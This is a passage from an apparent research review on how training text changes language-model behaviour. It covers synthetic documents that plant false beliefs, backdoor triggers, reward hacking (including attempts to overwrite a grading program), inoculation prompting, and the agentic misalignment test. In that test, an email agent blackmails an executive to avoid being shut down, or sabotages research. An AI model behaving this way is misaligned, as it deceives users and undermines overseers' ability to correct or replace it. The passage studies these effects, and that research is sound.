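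Another task tested whether larger models rely more on descriptions. The models learned to write profiles of teachers from examples in which, say, 80% of European teachers were men. They were also given descriptions saying that nearly all teachers in one European country, absent from the examples, were women. The descriptions shifted the log-odds toward the described gender by 0.31 in the smallest GPT-3 model and 0.52 in the largest, which has over 400 times as many parameters. If a model that followed only the examples made 20% of that country's teachers women, these shifts would raise the share to about 25% and 30%. A model that followed the descriptions would make close to 90% of them women.

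Llama 2 7B moved by 1.46, enough to raise a probability from 20% to about 52%. So the influence of a description varied more between these two model families than with model size, though differences in finetuning may explain some of this.

The effect was more than an association between words. It remained when the descriptions used "men" and "women" but the model had to produce "male" and "female". It also remained, at about half the strength or less, when the descriptions mentioned only a country's largest cities and the test was about the country.

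### Descriptions that a model acts on

Longer and more varied documents can have much larger effects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 synthetic documents for each of 24 false claims. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all written as if the claim were true.

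The researchers then gave the models practical tasks, such as programming a smart oven or making a web page with a recipe. The models consistently acted on the false claims, except for those that contradicted basic science or history. The documents changed the programs the models wrote, even though they looked nothing like a programming task. The models also used the claims in calculations only loosely related to them, such as an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.

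Putting the claim in the prompt worked about as well on these tasks, but the model often gave it up when another model argued against it. Models trained on documents usually kept the belief through four turns of argument and even cited supporting details from the documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an attempt to close this gap by training a model to accept any facts listed in a tagged part of its prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the beliefs still withstood argument less well than those from training on documents. Models do, however, reason more easily from facts in the prompt than from facts learned in training.

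Very implausible claims produced less consistent results. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

These experiments changed the model's beliefs, which is different from changing its goals. A model that already has the goal of writing recipes that work will use whatever oven temperature it has learned is right. A norm against inventing references has to change what the model does when it already has accurate information, such as that only two references are available. Descriptions could still affect behaviour by changing the model's beliefs. For example, a model trained on thousands of statements that librarians welcome placeholder references might supply them to be helpful.

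Descriptions on the web also contradict each other, so it matters which ones a model absorbs. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements linking invented names to famous people, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each statement came from one of two sources, marked by a random string at its start. The data also included questions about the names, with answers that agreed with one source and contradicted the other.

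The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources, without any questions and answers. When they asked about the new names, the model's answers matched the statements from the reliable source more often. The difference was small but statistically significant, and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. In one test, the model did even better on statements marked with a string it had never seen before, so it had not simply learned to trust the reliable source.

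Berglund and colleagues found a similar effect with two invented news outlets. When one outlet had been right about 75% of the chatbots whose behaviour the training data demonstrated, GPT-3 repeated that outlet's description of other chatbots 92% of the time. But Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent authority of a document's source made little difference. The two results are compatible if a source gains influence by helping the model predict other text rather than by looking official. In that case, a university's citation rules would have more influence if the rest of the corpus showed scholars following them.

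### Conclusions that no document states

A model can also learn a fact that none of its training documents states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) finetuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and cities identified only by codes such as "City 50337". One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. That distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney, and the circles around several known cities meet at one point, in this case Paris. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no single example would reveal the location.

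When asked to identify City 50337 and the other hidden cities, the models were right 56% of the time. They also did better than chance on questions about the local food, which the training data never mentioned. Other models, trained on pairs of inputs and outputs from arithmetic functions, could write out definitions such as x + 14. Models trained on single coin flips could often indicate whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time, a distinction that takes more than a hundred flips to make with any confidence.

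GPT-3.5 did worse when given up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt, without being allowed to reason in writing, than when finetuned on them. Treutlein and colleagues take this as a sign that the models inferred the hidden facts during finetuning rather than when asked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but results varied a lot between runs and prompts, and the models struggled with more complicated functions.

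Filtering out every document that states a fact may still leave enough evidence for a model to infer it. The same kind of inference could also support good conduct. A model might infer from millions of accurate bibliographies that references should be real, even if it never read the rule.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested a related inference, from a chatbot's behaviour to its identity. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of Pangolin, Albatross and a new chatbot, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. After showing the model a conversation in which the assistant replied in German, they asked for its name. GPT-4o answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had seen no replies. It failed the same test for the other two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed for all three.

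### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund's work on Pangolin also led to the discovery of a serious limit. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each worded in 30 ways. When asked who composed the work, the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When the facts put the name first, it could describe the person from the name 50% of the time. In both cases, accuracy fell to about zero when the question reversed the order. The model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

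The problem seems to affect real knowledge too. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This comparison is less controlled, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. Models don't have this problem when the fact is in the prompt.

One of the experiments used instructions, which are closer to norms. Llama models were trained on rules about how to answer particular questions, along with 1,000 examples of other rules in use. The models followed a rule over 80% of the time when it gave the question before the answer, but less than 7% of the time, probably by chance, when it gave the answer first, as in "Answer with this when you see that".

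This suggests that developers should describe a situation before the right response to it. "When a user asks for five references and you know of two, list two" should work better than "List two references when a user asks for five and you know of no others." The order probably matters less for common norms, because people state them in both orders.

The reversal curse comes partly from predicting text from left to right. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reduced the problem by training models on each text both forwards and backwards. They point out that even trillions of tokens do not solve it, because many facts are too rare to appear in both orders. The same could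 be true of a norm that appears in only a few synthetic documents.

### What finetuning changes inside the model

Out-of-context reasoning may sometimes require only a simple change to the network. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025; not Wang's team at OpenAI) finetuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on tasks from earlier studies, changing only one layer. In one task, the model learned to choose the cautious option in dilemmas and then described itself as cautious, although the label never appeared in the training data.

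The researchers measured what the finetuning added to the model's activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions lay almost exactly along a single direction, whatever the text was about. To a good approximation, the finetuning had turned the activations h into

h′ = h + v

where v is a constant vector. This is the same operation as steering with a persona vector. The words most closely associated with v included "cautious" and "lowering", with equivalents in other languages. The base model already had a direction for caution, which affected both its choices and its descriptions of itself, so pushing along that direction changed both. When the researchers trained only a vector and left the rest of the model alone, it worked at least as well as ordinary finetuning on the tasks without a backdoor.

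The vector was constant in some experiments, but for hidden cities and functions, the researchers added the directly trained vector only where the codename appeared, so it changed how the model processed that name but not the rest of the text. The table compares a single vector with a separate one for each name. Wang and colleagues directly tested only the first entry, and the others are inferences from how the experiments worked.

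| Observation | One vector for all text | A vector for each name |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained on cautious choices calls itself cautious | Explains it | Not needed |
| One model learns the identities of five hidden cities | Does not explain it | Explains it |
| One finetuning run moves two European countries in opposite directions | Does not explain it | Explains it |
| A model can get from a name to a description but not back | Does not explain it | Explains it |
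| A model combines two documents to answer as Pangolin | Does not explain it | Needs a further step |
| A model learns more from a source that was reliable before | Does not explain it | Does not explain it |

The opposite movements come from Meinke and Evans's experiment, in which the same data described teachers as mostly women in one European country and mostly men in another. A single push towards "female" would have moved the results for both countries in the same direction. A vector for each name would also fit the reversal curse. The name "Uriah Hawthorne" could bring up the description, but a question that contains only the description lacks the name needed to trigger the vector.

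In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues isolate this kind of change. They train only the representations of new tokens on statements such as a < b and b < c, then test the model on how a compares with c.

The researchers gave a model a backdoor by training it to take risks only when a trigger appeared. Adding one vector at the last token produced the right behaviour almost every time, which is surprising because behaviour that depends on a trigger seems to need more than adding a constant vector. The vector probably changed how strongly the model responded to the trigger. Neither this model nor the version with ordinary finetuning could report that it had a backdoor.

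The account leaves a large gap on whether descriptions alone can change behaviour, because every task in the study taught the model through examples rather than statements about how it behaves. A constant vector could plausibly explain why training on narrow examples has broad effects, but the study included no test of whether it explains Pangolin.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training process. They found that after the first stage, learning a statement from the reliable source moved the parameters in a direction closer to the one needed to learn the matching answers. They do not know what causes this alignment. The model did not seem to use a name's source when answering, since a simple classifier could not identify that source from the model's activations.

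How a model already stores a fact may also affect whether that fact influences anything else. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) separates "active" facts, which support new inferences, from "inert" ones, which a model can only recall. One test checked whether a model taught to pair Paris with "crab" would then give the same answer for Munich. The best predictor of such generalisation was whether a simple linear classifier could read the relevant fact from the model's activations before finetuning. How well the model could recall the fact predicted it less well. A model might therefore recall a rule accurately without the rule affecting anything else it does.

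### Descriptions that later training can exploit

A description that hardly changes behaviour by itself can still affect what a model learns later. Berglund and colleagues showed this with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. One had read about all the chatbots, and the other had read the same documents without those about Pangolin. They then used reinforcement learning to train both to write film reviews as Pangolin, with the reward

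R = sentiment + 10 × (1 if the review is in German, otherwise 0)

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1 according to how positive the review is. Nothing in the prompt mentioned German. The copy that had not read about Pangolin learned to write glowing reviews in English and never got above a reward of about 0.95. The other copy was writing in German 88% of the time after 500 steps, and its average reward reached about 9.2.

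Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does. In the earlier test, a model of this size answered in German about 9% of the time after reading the descriptions. That rate is low, but it meant there were some German answers to reward during training.

Imran and colleagues found a similar advantage with supervised finetuning. They trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers with a rising share of words that began with vowels. The version already trained on descriptions of Axolotl reached 50% vowel words after four rounds, while the version without that training needed all seven. The descriptions made no significant difference to GPT-4o mini.

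Marks and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to behaviour closer to real misconduct. They trained a model on documents about biases in reward models, which score an assistant's answers during reinforcement learning. The model then exploited biases that nobody had demonstrated to it. Wang and colleagues cite this as a case of out-of-context reasoning leading to sycophancy. Developers would want to prevent this behaviour, unlike answering in German, and ordinary web text contains plenty of discussion of such biases.

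### How much a description could add to a harm

A shift of 0.58 in log-odds raises a 1% chance of a behaviour to about 1.8%, but a 50% chance to 64%. Descriptions should therefore affect behaviour most when a model is close to undecided. After listing two real papers on slate-roof mosses, a model may well be undecided about whether to write a third entry, so even a weak effect could change many answers.

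The variety of the text matters as well. A code of conduct that a thousand universities have copied word for word resembles the 300 identical descriptions from which GPT-3 learned almost nothing. Discussion of fabricated references in many different articles is closer to the varied documents that worked. The text also needs to connect the behaviour to the assistant. A rule about what authors must not do requires the model to infer that it counts as an author, and the 2023 models usually failed at this kind of step.

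Statements that chatbots invent references are common on the web, vary in wording, and name the assistant as the one that does it. Of all the text about fabrication, they may be the most likely to change how a model behaves, and they would make it fabricate more unless the criticism that usually accompanies them counteracts the effect.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) provides the most direct evidence that a description alone can change harmful behaviour. The articles that changed how often Claude cheated discussed cheating but never showed it. The researchers describe the work as preliminary. Later training largely removed the effect on cheating. If it can do the same for the effect of statements about invented references, that effect should be largest in requests that post-training rarely covers, such as requests for references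 on an obscure subject.

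## Whether text that condemns a harm teaches a model to avoid it

Web pages about invented references usually criticise the practice, and guides to insecure code usually warn against it. A language model may not learn to avoid these practices from such warnings the way a person would, because pretraining rewards it for predicting the text that follows a warning, whether or not that text heeds the warning.

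A programming guide might print "DO NOT USE" above a database query that would let an attacker read private records. Training on the guide makes the model better at writing insecure queries, and nothing in that passage trains it to write secure ones.

Prediction does also reward knowing when insecure code appears. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 database queries, of which 300 are insecure, and a warning precedes 290 of the insecure ones and none of the others (the numbers are made up). A model that imitates this corpus perfectly will write insecure code after a warning every time, but without a warning only 10 times in 710, or 1.4%. However, it will also write the warning itself 29% of the time. Its overall rate is

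p(insecure) = p(warning) · p(insecure | warning) + p(no warning) · p(insecure | no warning)

which comes to 0.29 × 1 + 0.71 × 0.014, or 30%. That is the same rate as if the corpus had contained no warnings. This is a strong case for scepticism because it holds even if the model understands the warnings perfectly. Warnings separate the bad code from the good without making it any rarer, so they help only if something keeps the model from writing the kind of text that carries a warning.

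### Insecure code with a warning on it

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested the effect of warnings by finetuning Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, on several kinds of material about insecure code, each mixed with clean code. The finetuned models then wrote functions in which it is easy to introduce a security flaw, such as database queries and logins.

| Material in the finetuning data | Answers with insecure code (%) | Answers that repeat the warning (%) |
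|---|---|---|
| None (no finetuning) | 16.7 | 0 |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3 | 0 |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7 | 100 |
| Prose about security flaws, without code | 33.3 | 12 |
| Mentions of flaws in fiction and news | 23.3 | 0 |
| Secure code only | 10.0 | 0 |

Enkhbayar found no statistically significant difference between insecure code with warnings and without them, and concludes that developers should treat negative examples as if they were positive ones. But the percentages of insecure code fit samples of about 30 answers per condition, which would mean 23 insecure answers with warnings and 25 without. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the warnings would then run from a 27 percentage point reduction in insecure answers to a 14 point increase, so the result is poor evidence that warnings make no difference.

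The comparison with the original model is much firmer, with 23 insecure answers against the original's 5. Training on insecure code clearly made this model write more of it, even though the training code came with warnings. The smaller effects in the table are less certain. Prose about security flaws seems to double the rate of insecure answers, but that is a difference of only about five answers. Secure code seems to lower the rate, but only by about two answers.

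Every answer from the warning-trained model also repeated the warning, so a user would see "DO NOT USE" at the top. In the formula above, p(warning) was 1, so the experiment measured only how often insecure code follows a warning, not what the model would write without one. About a quarter of the answers apparently put a warning above code that did not contain the flaw, which suggests that the model had learned a template for answering coding requests.

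The model could still write secure code. Enkhbayar tried 15 system prompts, and although instructions to be secure had no effect, telling the model that its training might be compromised reduced the rate of insecure code to zero. The experiment also differs greatly from pretraining, where a much larger model would read code that comes with warnings against it among vast amounts of ordinary code.

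### Labels that affect what the model writes

A label can work well if developers use it when the model generates text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, did this with models of 124 million parameters, trained from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, meaning rude or abusive language, and the researchers put a marker for good or bad text in front of it. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence. To generate text, the researchers prompted it with the good marker.

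Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining. Starting with the good marker steers the model away from the labelled text before it writes anything, which the warnings in Enkhbayar's data could not do.

Korbak and colleagues also tried discarding the worst documents. This was a strong alternative, but on two of their three tasks (avoiding personal information and following a style guide for code) it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method. Adding markers only after ordinary pretraining worked less well than adding them during pretraining. None of the methods made the models safe against an adversary, since ten rounds of searching for better hostile prompts kept raising the models' scores for unwanted output.

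*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a tag for unsafe content at scattered points in the harmful passages of the pretraining text. The researchers then used the kind of search described earlier to steer their 1.7-billion-parameter model away from the tag. After finetuning on school mathematics, the model complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% when the tags appeared only in instruction tuning.

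Where a label appears also matters. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Safe Data* that a randomly placed label can come before the harmful words it refers to, so it does not teach a model to judge what it has just written. They put a label after every passage, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category, and added an end-of-text marker after each "Unsafe" label. A model trained this way checks its own answer as it writes and stops if it labels a passage "Unsafe".

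Models that had practised this in both pretraining and post-training recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for models that had practised it only in post-training. They also resisted attacks much better. But this protection depends on the developer keeping control of the model. In one test, after being finetuned on harmful answers, the model complied with 7% of harmful requests when the developer added a few safety examples to the finetuning data and prompted the model to begin with a verdict. Without these two measures, it complied with 79.5%.

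### How toxic text can make a model easier to correct

Harmful text can be useful in pretraining even without labels. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways to make each model less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts about minorities and other groups.

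| Method used after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised finetuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic, but after every treatment it was less toxic than the model trained on clean text. The difference was largest for steering away from the direction associated with toxicity. Strong steering made both models worse at predicting text in general, especially the 4chan model. Weak steering did little damage and still left the 4chan model less toxic than the clean model was after strong steering.

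The proposed explanation relies on the overlap between directions discussed earlier. The researchers define the entanglement of a feature i as its greatest overlap with any other feature,

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1 in the model's activations. If a model seldom encounters toxic text, the direction for toxicity may lie close to the directions for unrelated things, and pushing against it disturbs those too. In a toy model with only four dimensions, adding data about a rare feature reduced its entanglement. In the Olmo models, simple classifiers could also detect toxicity in the activations more accurately after training on 4chan.

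An earlier study of filtering, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), fits this account. It found that removing toxic text made a model less likely to write such text but also worse at recognising it. Tice and colleagues found that spreading documents about badly behaved AIs through training led to better behaviour after post-training. The same mechanism might help explain this result, although nobody has tested whether it does.

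Steering the model away from toxicity worked best when about 10% of the data came from 4chan, and less well with more. Toxicity may also be unusually easy to steer away from, because it shows in the words themselves. An invented reference looks just like a real one, so adding more invented references to the data might not give the model a clearer direction to steer away from.

### Removing harmful text and rewriting it

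If harmful text without labels has mixed effects, a developer could remove it. This works best when the harm depends on specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without making them worse at unrelated tasks, and the effect lasted through finetuning on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

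Models that lacked the information could still use it when someone put it in the prompt. A model with a norm against helping to build weapons would then decline, whereas a model that only lacks the knowledge has no reason to. Ignorance is even less useful against behaviour that requires no special knowledge, such as inventing citations, because any model that has seen a bibliography can make up a plausible title.

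Maini and colleagues found that only removing harmful text from the pretraining data could make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. After finetuning on school mathematics, a model pretrained on raw web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while one pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%. When they added rewritten versions of moderately harmful pages, the rate fell to 33.6%. In one rewrite, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why it is so painful.

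Adding dialogues in which someone declines a harmful request lowered the rate to 25.1%, and then adding educational articles about the ethics of such requests lowered it to 20.0%. Each step kept the material from the one before, so the later reductions may depend on the earlier additions. The experiment also can't separate the effect of condemning a harm from the effect of having more varied text about it.

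In a more controlled setting, condemning a harm in the training text worked less well than removing it. Li, Tang and colleagues invented a medical world in which drugs, alone or in pairs, cause either good or bad outcomes. A model may explain what a drug does, including dangerous side effects, but it must not tell a user which drug would cause, say, heart failure. The researchers trained small models on differently treated versions of the text, taught all of them to refuse these requests, and then attacked them. One attack wrote the first words of the model's answer for it, and another finetuned the model on harmless data.

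Models trained without any passages that went from a bad outcome to its cause still gave harmful answers in 30.6% of cases under the first attack and 43.2% under the second. They had inferred how to get from outcome to cause from permitted statements about side effects. Keeping those passages but rewriting them to describe the outcome as dangerous led to higher rates of 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing all mention of bad outcomes brought both rates close to zero, but it also lowered accuracy on harmless questions from about 73% to 54%. The method with regular verdicts used the same filtered text and reached 7.6% and 2.2% without this loss of accuracy.

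The two studies probably disagree because they rewrote different things. A sentence that calls heart failure dangerous and then names a drug that causes it still contains the information a poisoner needs, whereas the conversation about the postcard contains no instructions. Condemnation therefore seems to help little when the information itself is harmful, and rewriting seems to help most when it leaves out the part someone could copy.

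### Documents that deny that a model cheats

Reward hacking is a better test of a norm, because models can usually work out how to cheat without reading about it. Hu and colleagues trained models on articles that portrayed Claude either as a constant cheat or as an assistant that always tries to fulfil the user's intent. The two sets of articles mentioned reward hacking about equally often, so any difference between the resulting models should come mostly from their portrayal of Claude.

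The largest model cheated on 4.7% of tasks before this training, 9.1% after training on documents stating that Claude cheats, and 3.5% after training on documents stating that it does not. For a smaller model, Claude Haiku, the rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. The tasks included writing a persuasive review of a phone, where cheating meant playing down its reported faults. A more serious form of cheating, trying to overwrite the program that grades the model's code, was rare but followed the same pattern. It occurred in 0.02% of attempts before the training, 0.09% after the documents stating that Claude cheats, and 0.01% after those stating that it does not.

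Text that denied the behaviour reduced it a little, which a simple theory of exposure would not predict. But after training on documents that said Claude never cheats, the largest model's private reasoning mentioned seeking reward 2.2% of the time, up from 0.5%. Some of these documents argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward, so they taught the model to think about reward even while steering it towards better behaviour.

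Models do not always learn from denials this well. Mayne and colleagues (2026) use the term "negation neglect" for a model's difficulty in learning that something is false from documents that say so. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) say in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* that the problem extends to statements about safety-relevant behaviour.

In a small, informal experiment on reward hacking in 2026, a researcher took documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests and added warnings to the beginning and end of each that its content was false. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model learned about the tricks from these documents just as it did from the originals. During reinforcement learning on problems with faulty tests, the version trained on the originals and the version trained on the documents with warnings both started to cheat, at similar rates, while a model trained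 on neither set did not.

The result is suggestive at best because each version had only two training runs. The models mostly cheated by copying the expected answers into their code, which was not one of the tricks in the documents. The model without documents also spent much of its training learning to keep its reasoning short. Finally, the warnings said that the tricks did not exist, rather than that using them was wrong, and a model could reasonably ignore that claim once it finds that cheating works.

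The documents in Hu's experiment may have worked better because they gave the model something to imitate. Besides denying the behaviour, they described what Claude does instead.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting labels training data with an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. Suppose a developer has thousands of programming solutions, some of which pass their tests by cheating, and can't tell which. The developer adds an instruction such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" to every training prompt, and removes it when the model goes into use. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried this in four settings in *Inoculation Prompting*. The models learned the useful skill, such as programming, but picked up much less of the bad behaviour.

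Their explanation is that the instruction removes the pressure on the model to change. Suppose a model would cheat on a problem with probability 0.01 normally but 0.8 when told to. Without the instruction, training it to predict a cheating answer starts with a loss of −log 0.01, or 4.6, which the model could greatly reduce by becoming more prone to cheating. With the instruction, the loss starts at only 0.2. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that most increased the bad behaviour before training generally protected best against learning it.

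The method also works in reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues, as quoted in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), changed one line of the system prompt to make reward hacking acceptable. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but its broader misalignment fell by 75–90%. They suggest that permission breaks a link the model learned in pretraining between reward hacking and other bad behaviour.

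If a model that learns to cheat also adopts other traits that its pretraining text associates with cheats, condemning cheating in that text could have an unwelcome effect. The more consistently the text presents cheats as bad people, the more of their other bad traits the model may adopt if later training accidentally rewards cheating. This would not affect a model that never learned to cheat.

Inoculated models have still learned the behaviour. Tan and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), finetuned models on insecure code with a system prompt describing a malicious assistant. The models seemed well behaved without that prompt, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back. A prompt about writing code also brought it back to some degree, even when it asked for secure code. Wichers and colleagues also found that inoculation sometimes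 made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

The label works here but failed in Enkhbayar's experiment, probably because of who supplies it. An inoculation prompt is part of the input, so the developer can remove it. Enkhbayar's model learned to write the warning as part of its own answer, so nobody could remove it without changing how the model answers. The inoculation prompt also explains the bad behaviour, since an assistant that cheats when told to is only following instructions, whereas "DO NOT USE" doesn't explain why an assistant would go on to supply the code.

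### Teaching the label before the bad examples arrive

O'Brien, Young and colleagues tried to move inoculation into midtraining. They added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model and trained it on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that may misbehave in a mode marked by that token. In one document, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the AI in this mode recommends rest and ibuprofen. A researcher then explains in a note that the AI would normally tell the user to seek emergency care. The team next finetuned the model on dangerous advice, with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

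The model trained on the documents gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same finetuning without them. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The first model also kept harmless habits from the finetuning data, such as answering in German. But ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no midtraining, prevented dangerous advice better and did about as well on the broader tests.

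The bad behaviour also appeared outside the special mode. Telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the token, raised the rate of dangerous advice from 21% to 51%, and "sandbox mode" raised it to 38%. After reinforcement learning, even a prompt that denied being in the special mode often triggered the bad behaviour. The model seems to have learned which words go with misbehaviour better than what the documents meant by them.

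Adding more documents did not fix this. In a separate series of runs, the rate of dangerous advice fell to 26% with 300 million tokens of documents but rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. The researchers suspect negation neglect, since each document shows an AI misbehaving while limiting that behaviour to the special mode, and with enough repetition the misbehaviour may stand out more than the limit. The method also did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results on one with 550 billion, so the settings that suited one model may not have suited the others.

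### Condemning an act and declining it

These results point to a distinction between text that shows an act and calls it bad, and text in which someone considers the act and declines. Both condemn the act, but they teach a model to continue text differently. For example, a guide for students who need five references and have found only two could print an invented third under the heading "Never do this". It could instead tell the story of a student who thinks of inventing a third, realises that a reader would look for it and not find it, and hands in a list of two. Learning to predict the first version gives a model practice at inventing a reference, while learning to predict the second gives it practice at deciding not to.

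Much of the evidence fits the idea that models learn to avoid a harm more from text that shows it being refused or avoided than from text that only condemns it. Code presented with warnings against it still taught a model to write such code, and calling a drug's effect dangerous did not stop models from naming the drug. Maini and colleagues made a model safer by adding refusals to rewritten text, and training on documents in which Claude does not cheat reduced cheating. Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs, in which an AI rejects one action and takes another, had a larger effect than any of these.

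Other results fit less well. The text that best preserved refusals in the experiments by Lu and colleagues contained unsafe draft answers followed by critiques, which is close to showing an act and labelling it bad. Minder and colleagues improved their models' choices with comments that judged harmful passages, even though nobody in those passages declined to do the harm. Perhaps criticism also works when the model learns to produce it as its own judgment, as with the verdicts in *Beyond Safe Data*. The model doesn't get that practice from a heading that someone else has put above a bad example.

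O'Brien, Young and colleagues happened to include something close to a direct comparison. In one version of their documents, the AI behaved well even in the special mode, where misbehaviour would have been plausible. These documents protected the model less than ones that showed misbehaviour only in that mode, and they failed to contain the misalignment under reinforcement learning. But the later training rewarded dangerous advice in the same mode where these documents had shown good behaviour. The comparison therefore tested whether the effect of stories about good conduct can survive thousands of bad examples, and the documents that labelled misbehaviour as part of the mode had an advantage because they provided an explanation for those examples.

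The distinction is therefore plausible but not well established. None of these experiments compared the same harmful act written as a story of declining and as a labelled example, at equal length and in the same format. The two also differ in more than their endings, because stories of declining show the model a good answer, as secure code also does without a story, and often resemble the conversations researchers later use to test the model. A developer choosing between the two has some reason to prefer the story, and a stronger reason to avoid including a usable example of the harm, however it is labelled.

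## Whether reasons generalise better than examples

Most examples of good conduct fit several rules, so a story about declining a harmful act could help a model learn the intended rule by also giving the reason for declining. For example, a student who hands in two references instead of five might just have run out of time. If the story says the student did it for the reader's sake, it illustrates a rule that also covers footnotes, quotations and court filings.

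A team at Google DeepMind used example conversations to try to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification of vague requests. Each example was sensible by itself, but the model began to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

Much of the evidence on whether reasons help comes from two studies that Anthropic published in May 2026, one of them from its fellowship programme. Both rely on the same test.

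### An email agent about to be replaced

In the agentic misalignment test (Lynch et al., 2025), a model works as a company's email agent. In one version, its instructions give it the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the company's emails that it is about to be wiped and that Kyle, who has the authority to wipe it, is having an affair. Nobody suggests blackmail. The model can threaten to expose the affair, or it can answer its emails and let the shutdown go ahead. Other versions give it the chance to leak company data or put an employee in danger. Models that choose blackmail often acknowledge the ethical problem and then argue that their goal is more important.

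The situation is very different from the conversations developers traditionally used to teach good conduct, in which a user openly asks for something harmful and the model loses nothing by refusing. The email agent has to use tools, read a lot of material and notice an opportunity for harm that no one has pointed out. To behave well, it must also accept its own replacement. The test therefore meets two of the conditions for a learned norm, because the format is new and the model loses something by following the norm.

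Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes failed this test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations. Training in good conduct might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or the behaviour might have been a side effect of training in other skills. Or the training in good conduct, which then consisted almost entirely of chat without tools, might not have covered such situations. In that case, the model would treat the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behave as its pretraining text suggested an AI would. They favour this last explanation, partly because misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning even without special measures.

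In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. This suggests that some of what the model had learned about good conduct applied only to the character called Claude. But misbehaviour was still fairly common under that name, so a gap between the model and its character can't explain all of it. Kutasov and colleagues think the model probably learned its other expectations from science fiction. This is a guess, because they did not train a version of Claude without the science fiction.

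### Declining with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4 by finetuning it on examples of good behaviour in situations very similar to the tests used to measure it. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal finds an unethical way to achieve it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. Finetuning on these transcripts lowered the model's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%.

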